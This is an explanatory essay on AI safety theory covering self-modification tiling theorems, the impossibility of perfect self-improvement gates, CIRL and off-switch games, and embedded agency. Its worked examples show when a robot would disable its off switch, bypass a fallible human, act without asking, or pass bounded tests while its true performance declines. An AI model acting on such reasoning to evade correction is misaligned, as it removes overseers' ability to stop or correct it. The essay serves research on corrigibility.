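If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π₁) = E(u | π₂).

A world is fair if policies that lead to the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. A world that penalises agents for walking east is fair, because they can walk another way, but one that penalises them for being written in C++ rather than Python is not. Any theorem of this sort needs some such assumption, since otherwise the world could penalise agents for leaving themselves unchanged.

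Under Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification (Theorem 1). Any self-modifying policy π has an effective policy, eff(π), which contains no self-modification and is therefore its own effective policy. Since π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by Policy Fairness, so eff(π) does as well as π without self-modification.

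The theorem allows ties, so the robot might still pick up the soldering iron, but only if the resulting behaviour were also among the best by its original utility function.

This covers Omohundro's book-loving agent. If it adopted the arsonist's goal, its effective policy would include burning the library, which its present utility function scores badly. It also helps with Shulman's revenge case. If an opponent backs down because the agent would retaliate, a UDT 1.1 agent can include retaliation in its policy without changing its values. If the opponent reads the agent's memory and rewards it for storing a particular utility function, regardless of what it then does, the world is unfair in the relevant sense and the theorem doesn't apply.

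### Trusting a choice not yet made

Demski and colleagues find their own theorem unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation. The robot in the morning therefore leaves no decisions that it must trust the robot in the evening to make. No powerful agent could plan its response to every possible observation in advance, and under the Vingean principle it shouldn't need to.

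The older version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time and may be unsure what it will choose in other situations. This is more realistic, but it can cause coordination failures. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is the second round, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, it presses red in this one too, so it may be stuck with $5 and would then have a good reason to rewrite itself.

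One way to exclude these cases is to assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when judged individually. Together with Policy Fairness, this assumption implies that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. They wanted the trust to come from the agent's knowledge of how it decides.

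Their Theorem 3 comes closer. It reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 from five assumptions, which for the robot amount to the following:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: soldering changes exactly one entry in the table, which must be for some other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: soldering in the tunnel is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, given that the robot will take the tunnel on a rainy evening anyway.
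- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the robot imagines working out the best combination of a morning action and an evening route. It values "whichever route that calculation picks" at least as highly as it would if it knew which route this was.
- *Action Coordination*: the robot is certain that the evening route that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the robot is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know what it will choose.

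The proof compares soldering with the robot's ordinary morning actions, meaning those that don't modify it:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering in the tunnel is worth as much as pretending to solder and then taking the tunnel.
2. Pretending is an ordinary action, so the best ordinary action followed by the tunnel is worth at least as much.
3. The best combination of an ordinary action and any evening route is worth at least as much again.
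4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects no less if all it knows about the evening is that it will take the route from the best combination.
5. By Action Coordination, this is the route that the robot would pick by considering the evening alone.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot already knows that it will pick its route that way. So soldering is worth no more than the best ordinary morning action.

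The robot trusts its evening self without predicting the route, which is an advance on Theorem 1. Line 4 is the weak point. As an invented example, suppose the robot has a thousand routes to choose from and would value the best one at 80 points if it considered that route. It hasn't yet gone through the list, so it expects only 75 points from "whichever route I pick". Soldering in the best route would then look better than leaving the choice open. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the robot to expect at least 80 points before it has found the route.

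Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They say it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent needn't know its future actions, but it must estimate their quality as well as if it did.

The other restrictions also matter for goal stability. The theorem covers changes to one entry in the table, but replacing a utility function would change many. The formalism assumes that every self-modification works, so it excludes the coding mistakes that made people want a proof. Demski and colleagues expect to relax the one-entry limit, but not to remove it for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never finishes observing the consequences.

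Demski and colleagues would like to base a better theorem on logical induction, but UDT relies on the agent's original probabilities, and a logical inductor's early probabilities are nearly arbitrary. A variant of Omega's game suggests what a solution might look like. In this variant, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega asks what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the best policy is to use them, and to pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over every set of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses it saw and pay. So a UDT agent uses what it has learned when this helps, and Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for what it learns by thinking. Sam Eisenstat has found a way to treat a logical inductor's changing probabilities as observations. Demski and colleagues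 conjecture that this and a few further conditions would be enough for a theorem, but they haven't proved one.

### Allowing for a small error

In 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaced the assumption at line 4 with a weaker one, which lets the agent undervalue its future choice by up to some amount ε. In the example, ε is 5 points, the difference between 80 and 75. The proof uses the assumption only once, so this error is added once and no later step magnifies it. The proof then shows that no self-modifying action looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. Errors in Action Coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its decision procedure add to this bound in the same way.

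If ε were fixed, the agent's temptation would never go away, so the argument uses an agent that learns over many rounds. The agent tries rules that each come with a predicted reward, and stops relying on those that repeatedly earn less than predicted. Under further conditions on what the agent can observe and predict, its average error tends to zero.

An agent's average error can tend to zero while it continues to make large errors. Suppose the agent is badly wrong in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By round 10,000 it has made 100 serious errors, or 1 per cent, and the percentage keeps falling. That may be good enough for choosing a route home, but not for rewriting a goal, because one bad round could be the last in which the original goal has any influence.

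The relaxed proof also keeps the assumption of independence, which means that the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choice in the other. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 if a good choice follows and 0.2 if a bad one does, while B is worth 0.8 and 0.1. A is better either way. But if the agent takes choosing A as a sure sign that it will choose badly later, and choosing B as a sure sign that it will choose well, it expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. The manuscript can drop this assumption by proving only a limited form of optimality, or by requiring the agent to explore.

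### Why no test can recognise every improvement

The theorems about UDT take the agent's judgement of its options as given. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether a program could make that judgement correctly in general. They consider a gate, an automated test that compares the current program p with a proposed replacement q and always finishes with "accept" or "reject". They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

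Suppose a program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a replacement that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), outputs 0 if the gate accepts q, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. The program q has to refer to its own code, and Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement on p. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has rejected an improvement. This is a *diagonal* argument, which uses the same kind of self-reference as the proof of Löb's theorem.

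Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are classical and that the result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. They also show that some natural workarounds fail, such as requiring the gate only to pick one improvement from any list that contains one, or letting it toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time. If a coin-tossing gate existed, another program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and accept whenever the gate accepts in at least half of them, weighted by probability, and that program would be a perfect gate. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human.

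For Friendly AI, goal stability requires only that the agent never accept a bad rewrite, so even a gate that rejects everything meets the standard. A more useful gate accepts a rewrite q only with a formal proof that q is better. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a self-rewriting program, works this way. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a false improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real ones. The machine can be safe if its designers accept slower progress.

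Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much stronger conclusion. He considers a fixed procedure for self-modification that preserves a safety property in some programs and destroys it in others. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the property will survive the next step, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certified safety.

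The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because it only rules out a method that works for every program. A designer needs an answer for just one program, and can choose one whose answer is easy to find. Suppose the safety property is that a program always stops and never outputs a number above 100. If every rewrite has to pass its answers through a fixed filter with a time limit and a cap of 100, the property survives every rewrite, even if the behaviour behind the filter changes. The theorem doesn't apply to this procedure, because the procedure never destroys the property.

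### Passing the test while getting worse

Bounded tests avoid the diagonal argument. Suppose the gate runs every candidate on a limited list for at most T steps each. It will find an improvement in the bounded score whenever the list contains one. The program q no longer causes a problem, because it would have to run the entire gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

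However, the guarantee covers only what the gate measures, and Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of programs that shows how far this can diverge from real performance. In an example with ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so its true score is 10 and its bounded score is 0. Its replacement solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all, which raises the bounded score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. Each later replacement solves one more task quickly but one fewer overall. After five updates, both scores are 5. Every update met the gate's criterion, and none of the programs was trying to deceive it.

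Present-day systems rely on tests of this kind. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical self-improving systems have abandoned the proofs that Schmidhuber required. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, can rewrite its own code but depends on outside benchmarks to tell whether a change helped. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget, which would expose the lost slow solutions. They leave open how fast performance could decline if the program proposing the updates adapts to the schedule.

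### What remains of the original target

For agents that reason with probabilities, the theorems so far support only the claim that the agent doesn't expect to gain by changing itself, which is narrower than goal stability. This strengthens Omohundro's informal argument and makes its hidden assumption about fairness explicit. But an agent can meet every condition in the theorems and still ruin its goal through a bad estimate or a faulty rewrite, because the theorems define success by what the agent expects. A gate that accepts only proven improvements could block faulty rewrites, but the Löbian obstacle would return if the agent tried to replace the gate with one at least as strong.

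## What assistance games prove

The theorems about assistance games concern one goal, helping a human, whereas those about self-modification apply to any goal. The two central results are a way to turn the game into an ordinary planning problem and a proof that, in a very small game, the machine has a reason to leave its off switch working.

### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a CIRL game between a human and a robot by the following parts:

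- S, the set of possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s′ follows when the two act in state s
- Θ, the set of possible values of the reward parameter θ
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior over the starting state and θ
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

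The game starts with a draw of the starting state and θ from the prior, P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Step t adds γᵗ · R to a total that the players share. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. Each player's policy can depend on everything that player has seen, and the optimal policy pair is the one with the highest expected total under the prior.

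The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the rules require neither. In one example, the human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the optimal pair, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes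 that she acts as though nobody were watching, in which case she would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

If the robot has the option of doing nothing, the possible policy pairs include one in which the human works alone while the robot stands idle. The optimal pair is by definition no worse than that, so on average over the prior, the human does at least as well with the robot as without it. She may still do worse for a particular unusual θ.

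### Replacing two players with one planner

Finding the best pair of policies for two players with different information is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the problem is easier in CIRL, because the human's only private information is θ.

An imagined coordinator sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a table with one action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her own θ. The coordinator sees what she did, updates its probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule, and issues the next instructions.

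The coordinator is a single agent planning in a world with one hidden part. Researchers call this kind of problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, and have general algorithms for it. By Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper, every CIRL game has a matching POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, in which the coordinator can match the payoff of any policy pair. Some optimal policy pair therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for θ.

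The coordinator still has many instructions to choose from. There are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| possible tables for the human, and each can be paired with any of the robot's actions. With three actions per player and ten values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 choices at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in this number, which limits the method to very small games, and that the reduction is optimal only if the human always picks the best action.

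Theorem 1 is therefore about a pair of policies that the two players could have agreed on before the human saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human's policy. A robot that follows its policy perfectly may still do badly if the human does not follow the other one.

Ten years later, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studied whether the two players could learn to coordinate. The players repeat a one-step game many times, with a new θ in each round. The human sees θ and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. The assistant then sees the reward, which the original robot might not. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight.

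They give efficient algorithms for both players whose total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of that benchmark. Over T rounds, the total shortfall below this level grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so playing sixteen times as many rounds about halves the average shortfall per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, a statement about which problems computers can solve quickly that is widely believed to be false.

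This is close in form to the theorem Russell hoped for, which compares a machine's behaviour with the best achievable. But the human also has to run an algorithm. Before each action, she works out what an ideal planner would have both players do, then plays her part. The sequence of preferences also has to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn if later preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

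### Why a robot would leave its off switch alone

The best-known theorem about assistance games comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) and concerns a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can disable its off switch and act at once, for a payoff of U; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

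The proof compares the three options:

1. Acting at once is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. The best the robot can do without asking is therefore max(E[U], 0).
2. A rational human lets the action proceed when U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. The result is U in the first case and 0 in the second, which is max(U, 0). Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)].
3. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Taking averages, E[max(U, 0)] is at least max(E[U], 0).

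So a robot facing a rational human never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. The gain over acting is the expected harm that the human prevents, and the gain over switching off is the expected benefit that she allows. This is an instance of a general result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker expect to do worse.

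The argument depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If lightning hit the switch with some fixed probability instead, waiting would be worth something between 0 and E[U], and could never be worth more than the larger of the two. In 2015, Nate Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky tried to make an agent accept shutdown by adding terms to a known utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Uncertainty about U gives the agent a positive reason to keep the switch.

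Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

If the robot waits, the human correctly allows a good action with probability 1 − ε and mistakenly allows a bad one with probability ε. Waiting is therefore worth

10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε).

Waiting is worth more than acting when the human's error rate, ε, is less than 1 − p. With p = 0.6 and a human who never errs, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. If she errs 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 3, so the robot still defers. If she errs 45 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 1.5, so the robot acts without her.

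Since 1 − p is the probability that the action is bad, a robot inclined to act defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its action will bypass a human who is wrong 2 per cent of the time, because acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.7. A robot that is certain of its action is indifferent between acting and waiting if the human is perfect, and will bypass her if she might make a mistake.

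### Human error

People tend to make more mistakes when little is at stake, so a fixed error rate is crude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who allows an action worth U to her with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means she is less reliable. With β = 1, she allows an action worth 3 about 95 per cent of the time and one worth 0.1 about 52 per cent of the time.

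Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when a robot should wait for such a human. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is optimal when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With σ = 1 and β = 1, the robot waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts if it expects more than that and switches itself off if it expects less. Doubling σ makes the range four times as wide, and doubling β halves it.

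A robot isn't always at fault when it bypasses the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the same calculation can lead a robot to bypass an adult whose reliability it has underestimated.

Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its reason to wait, but makes it less useful, because it learns too little from what people tell it. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

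### Costly questions and repeated play

The original game has no penalty for asking. If a question takes time and attention worth c to the human, the robot in the numerical example asks only when c is less than 10(1 − p − ε). With a perfect human, that limit is 4 when p = 0.6 and 0.5 when p = 0.95. A household robot that handles thousands of small objects a day will therefore stop asking about most of them. Few owners would want more questions, but each time the robot doesn't ask, nobody gets a chance to stop it before it acts.

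The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. In the example with p = 0.6, a robot that could learn U on its own without losing any utility would expect 6, because it would act only if the action were good. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot expects only 5 from waiting for her, so it would rather investigate alone.

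In a repeated game, the robot can lose future value by being switched off. Suppose a gardening robot proposes to mow the lawn, and the human can only say yes or press the off switch. She presses it. The robot could also water the plants on each of the next nine days, which it thinks is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 a day. If it could ignore the switch, stay idle today and ask about watering tomorrow, it would have a 50% chance of earning 90, which is worth 45 on average, compared with 0 for being off. The robot learned from the press that mowing was a bad idea but learned nothing about watering, so it has a reason to stay on.

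A third reply, "not that, but stay on", would remove this incentive if the human used it correctly, because she would then press the switch only when nothing else the robot could do was worth having. But she would have to judge all of the robot's remaining options, which is much harder than judging one proposal, and any mistakes would again give the robot a reason to override her.

Hadfield-Menell later studied a repeated version, the obedience game, with Smitha Milli. In an interview on the AI-risk podcast AXRP, he describes a human who orders one of ten actions in each round and a robot that may or may not comply. A robot that weighed each order against its own estimate produced more value than one that always obeyed, if its model included the things the human cared about. The robot's uncertainty also fell over the rounds, so its early behaviour was a poor guide to its later behaviour.

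### Misreading a rational human

Even a human who makes no mistakes may be unable to correct a robot that misinterprets her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a block-building task. The human and the robot have each placed one block and will each place one more. Shape A requires the human's next block to go at the side. Shape B requires one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

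The robot assumes that the human acts as if she were building alone. Someone who wants A would then always place her block at the side, while someone who wants B would do so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, its probability for A after seeing a block at the side is b / (b + ½(1 − b)), which equals 2b / (1 + b). Starting from b = 0.3, this is about 0.46. B still has the higher probability, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human puts her block on top, the robot adds one at the side and also completes B. So whenever b is below 1/3, a human who wants A can't get it with either move.

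In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot assumes that the human chooses her actions partly to inform it. If she wanted B, she would place her block on top, because that would leave the robot certain of her goal. So when she places it at the side, the robot infers that she wants A, whatever it believed at first. They prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game when the human can signal every goal with a distinct action.

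But someone who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot may put a block at the side, and the robot will then build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers consider such robots too sensitive to assumptions about people. They reply that the robot responds more to what the human does even if its model of her is inaccurate, so she has more control over the outcome. She can therefore get A, but she has to learn how the robot will interpret her.

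On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes an extreme version of the trade-off. A human moving through a maze could use left and right turns as a binary code that spells out her reward function. A robot that knows the code can learn the whole function, but if it uses a slightly different code, there is no limit to how badly it might behave, and it could even minimise what she wants. A robot that learns by watching her solve the maze gets less information, but it relies only on her being reasonably good at doing what she wants.

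### Private information on both sides

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

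| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide from her version number alone. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so she allows it only with version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. The human then allows modern code only if she has version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational human and a shared payoff, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking.

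Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing useful to the human's, there is still an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant need never defer. But a second example shows that the assistant can defer less when the human is better informed.

In this example, the system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Code A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on these versions respectively, and code B is worth −5, +3 and +3. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks permission and she allows the code only on version 2.0, so the expected payoff is 1. When she sees the full number, she can reject code B on version 1.0 and allow it on 1.1, but only if she knows that the code is B. The assistant can tell her this by asking only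 about B and running A without permission. The expected payoff is then 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant asked about both.

In these examples, the assistant also signals something about what it has seen by asking. It may not need to ask for that purpose if it can send a message first. If it can report everything it has observed, there is at least one optimal pair of policies for the human and the assistant in which the assistant always defers. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the assistant more messages, though not enough to report everything, can lead it to defer less often.

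Since the human and this assistant share a payoff, she benefits on average when it acts alone. Garber and colleagues worry about cases where the payoff function leaves out part of what she cares about. Acting alone could then increase the modeled payoff while harming her in ways the function omits.

### Several machines under one human

A machine can also fail to defer to a human when a second machine is involved. Agrawal and colleagues describe two AI agents that each control an advertising campaign and can launch it, scrap it or ask a marketing manager. If both campaigns run, the firm's payoff is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, with β = 1.

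If the second campaign is off, the first agent prefers to ask, since it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching. The second agent would also ask if the first campaign were off. But when both agents are active, the only stable outcome in which neither randomises is that both launch without asking. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from asking. Asking would let the manager run only the second campaign, an outcome the first agent expects to lose money.

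Agrawal and colleagues prove that this problem can't arise if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. Any number of agents that would each defer alone then also defer together. A small departure from exact additivity is enough to break the result. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, which is within the limit of 0.5 for σ = 1 and β = 1. Suppose also that running both actions adds a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent is acting, this agent's contribution is worth 0.55, so it stops asking.

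These failures depend on the human making mistakes. A perfectly rational manager who knew the true values would choose the best available combination, and an agent that asked would only give her more combinations to choose from. In the advertising example, the agents also hold opposite beliefs about the same campaigns and know that they disagree, which a designer might be able to prevent.

### Which agent the theorems describe

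On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell calls assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. They let researchers state assumptions about a human and a machine and work out what follows. For example, if even optimal play leaves the robot ignorant of part of θ, the players need to interact more before anyone deploys the robot. He thinks that building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would have practical benefits but would not, by itself, meaningfully reduce existential risk. Current inference methods can't track the kinds of uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need to track.

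The robot in the off-switch theorem is an ideal decision-maker. It gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, and chooses the option with the highest expected value for the human. The theorem proves that such a robot prefers to wait when there is a single decision, getting feedback has no drawback, and the human is rational and knows U. It doesn't show that any training method produces a robot like this. It also relies on the fixed-agent assumption, since acting, waiting and switching off all leave the robot's program unchanged.

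## The fixed agent outside the world, and what embedding it changes

No line of the CIRL definition states the fixed-agent assumption. It follows from what the definition leaves out.

### Where CIRL holds the robot fixed

The robot's program enters the game as a policy, πᴿ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as

πᴿ : [Aᴴ × Aᴿ × S]* → Aᴿ,

a function from everything the robot has seen so far to its next action. Someone outside the game chooses this function before the human sees θ, and the robot then follows it to the end. The robot may behave differently on Tuesday than on Monday because it has seen more, but the same function produces both days' behaviour.

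The transition rule, T, specifies only the next state of the world. An action can move a cup or disable a switch, but it can't replace πᴿ, because πᴿ isn't part of s. A modeller could imitate a rewrite by adding a variable to S and having T ignore the robot's choices whenever that variable has a certain value. But they would have to work out each possible rewrite in advance.

S also excludes the robot's beliefs. They follow from the prior and the history by Bayes' rule, so neither a power cut nor an engineer's edits can make them differ from the correct posterior.

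Finally, the reward doesn't depend on how much computing the robot does. In the model, a robot that needs a century to choose between two cups is as helpful as one that chooses at once. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that cuts the work of solving a CIRL game by an exponential factor. This matters a great deal to anyone who has to run the calculation, but it doesn't change the value of the game.

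### Changing the program and belonging to the world

An obvious repair is to add an action that rewrites πᴿ. The robot could then modify itself, but it still wouldn't be embedded.

A chess program might have one command besides its moves, which replaces its search routine. Nothing on the board can reach the computer it runs on, read its code or slow it down, so the program modifies itself from outside the world it acts on. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) cites several earlier analyses of this kind of direct self-modification, which found that an agent can avoid harming itself if it can predict how a change will affect its behaviour.

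Suppose two identical warehouse robots, whose programs nothing can alter, meet head-on in a narrow aisle, and each can either reverse or wait. Neither can modify itself, but both are embedded. Their processors slow down on hot days, so they have to stop deliberating at some point. They also run the same program in the same situation, so they make the same decision. If one waits, expecting the other to reverse, both will wait.

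CIRL leaves out both self-modification and embedding. Locking the robot's code would make the fixed-agent assumption true, but the robot would still be a physical object in the world it reasons about.

### What embedding adds

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, can hold the entire game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, with no clear boundary where inputs arrive and outputs leave. She is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

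The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), discards programs that contradict what it has seen, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. A 20-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. No computer could carry out this calculation, so AIXI itself is not among the programs it considers.

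Emmy has trouble even with the idea of choosing. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that can take a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent looks for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.

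Suppose the statement is provable. The agent will find the proof and take the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because its condition is false. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and an agent that searches for long enough will take the $5.

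The off-switch theorem compares acting with waiting. A robot outside the world can evaluate both by putting each into T. An embedded robot that can work out its own choice from its code might "prove" that waiting would be worse and so act at once, but the proof would be valid only because the robot never waits. Demski and Garrabrant list reasoning about actions an agent won't take as an open problem.

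### A world too large to model

CIRL assumes that the robot knows T and that its prior gives some probability to the true θ. An embedded robot can't hold an exact model of its world, because that model would have to include the robot, with the model inside it. So the truth may not be among its hypotheses.

Some guarantees for Bayesian prediction still hold. Suppose a robot gives one model of Harriet's behaviour a prior probability of 1/1,000. However long the robot watches her, the probability it assigns to her whole sequence of actions is at least a thousandth of the probability under that model. Over thousands of observations, the robot's average extra loss per prediction compared with that model is therefore tiny at most, even if all the robot's models are wrong.

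But an assistant needs to know θ, which it never observes, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that estimates of hidden quantities may be bad when the truth is missing from the prior. Beliefs may also swing back and forth forever. Suppose the robot assumes that Harriet either prefers tea and chooses it 70 per cent of the time, or prefers coffee and chooses tea 30 per cent of the time. In fact she likes them equally and picks at random. Each tea she chooses multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by 7/3, and each coffee divides them by the same factor. If the robot starts from even odds, it will be 98.6 per cent sure that she prefers tea once she has chosen five more teas than coffees. By the earlier calculation, it will then bypass a human who errs 2 per cent of the time. Chance will eventually produce an equal excess of coffees, and the robot will become just as sure that she prefers coffee.

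Demski and Garrabrant also imagine playing CIRL with a toddler. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or may want things that make sense only in a mistaken picture of the world. In either case, there may be no true θ for the prior to include. The problem gets worse as the assistant becomes more capable, because it comes to understand the world in terms the person it serves doesn't share.

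### Code that other people can read

In CIRL, the human sees what the robot does. A real robot also has files that its owner, its manufacturer or a burglar might open. Reading those files can help the owner. In the block-building task, a human who could read how the robot interprets each placement would know which placement to use.

However, files that others can read affect the world in ways that don't depend on the robot's behaviour. Suppose a robot is bargaining for a sofa on Harriet's behalf, and the seller's software can read the robot's estimate of the most she would pay. The seller asks for exactly that amount, whether it is £900 or £600, so the robot can get her a better price by not finding out her limit.

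Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents that, like the CIRL robot, treat what people tell them as evidence about a fixed θ. Such an agent's only reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative about θ, provided that the evidence does not affect the world directly, carries no information about how the world works, and is not itself something the reward depends on. The seller's software violates the first condition. It also violates Policy Fairness from the tiling theorems, since two robots that bargain identically can get different prices.

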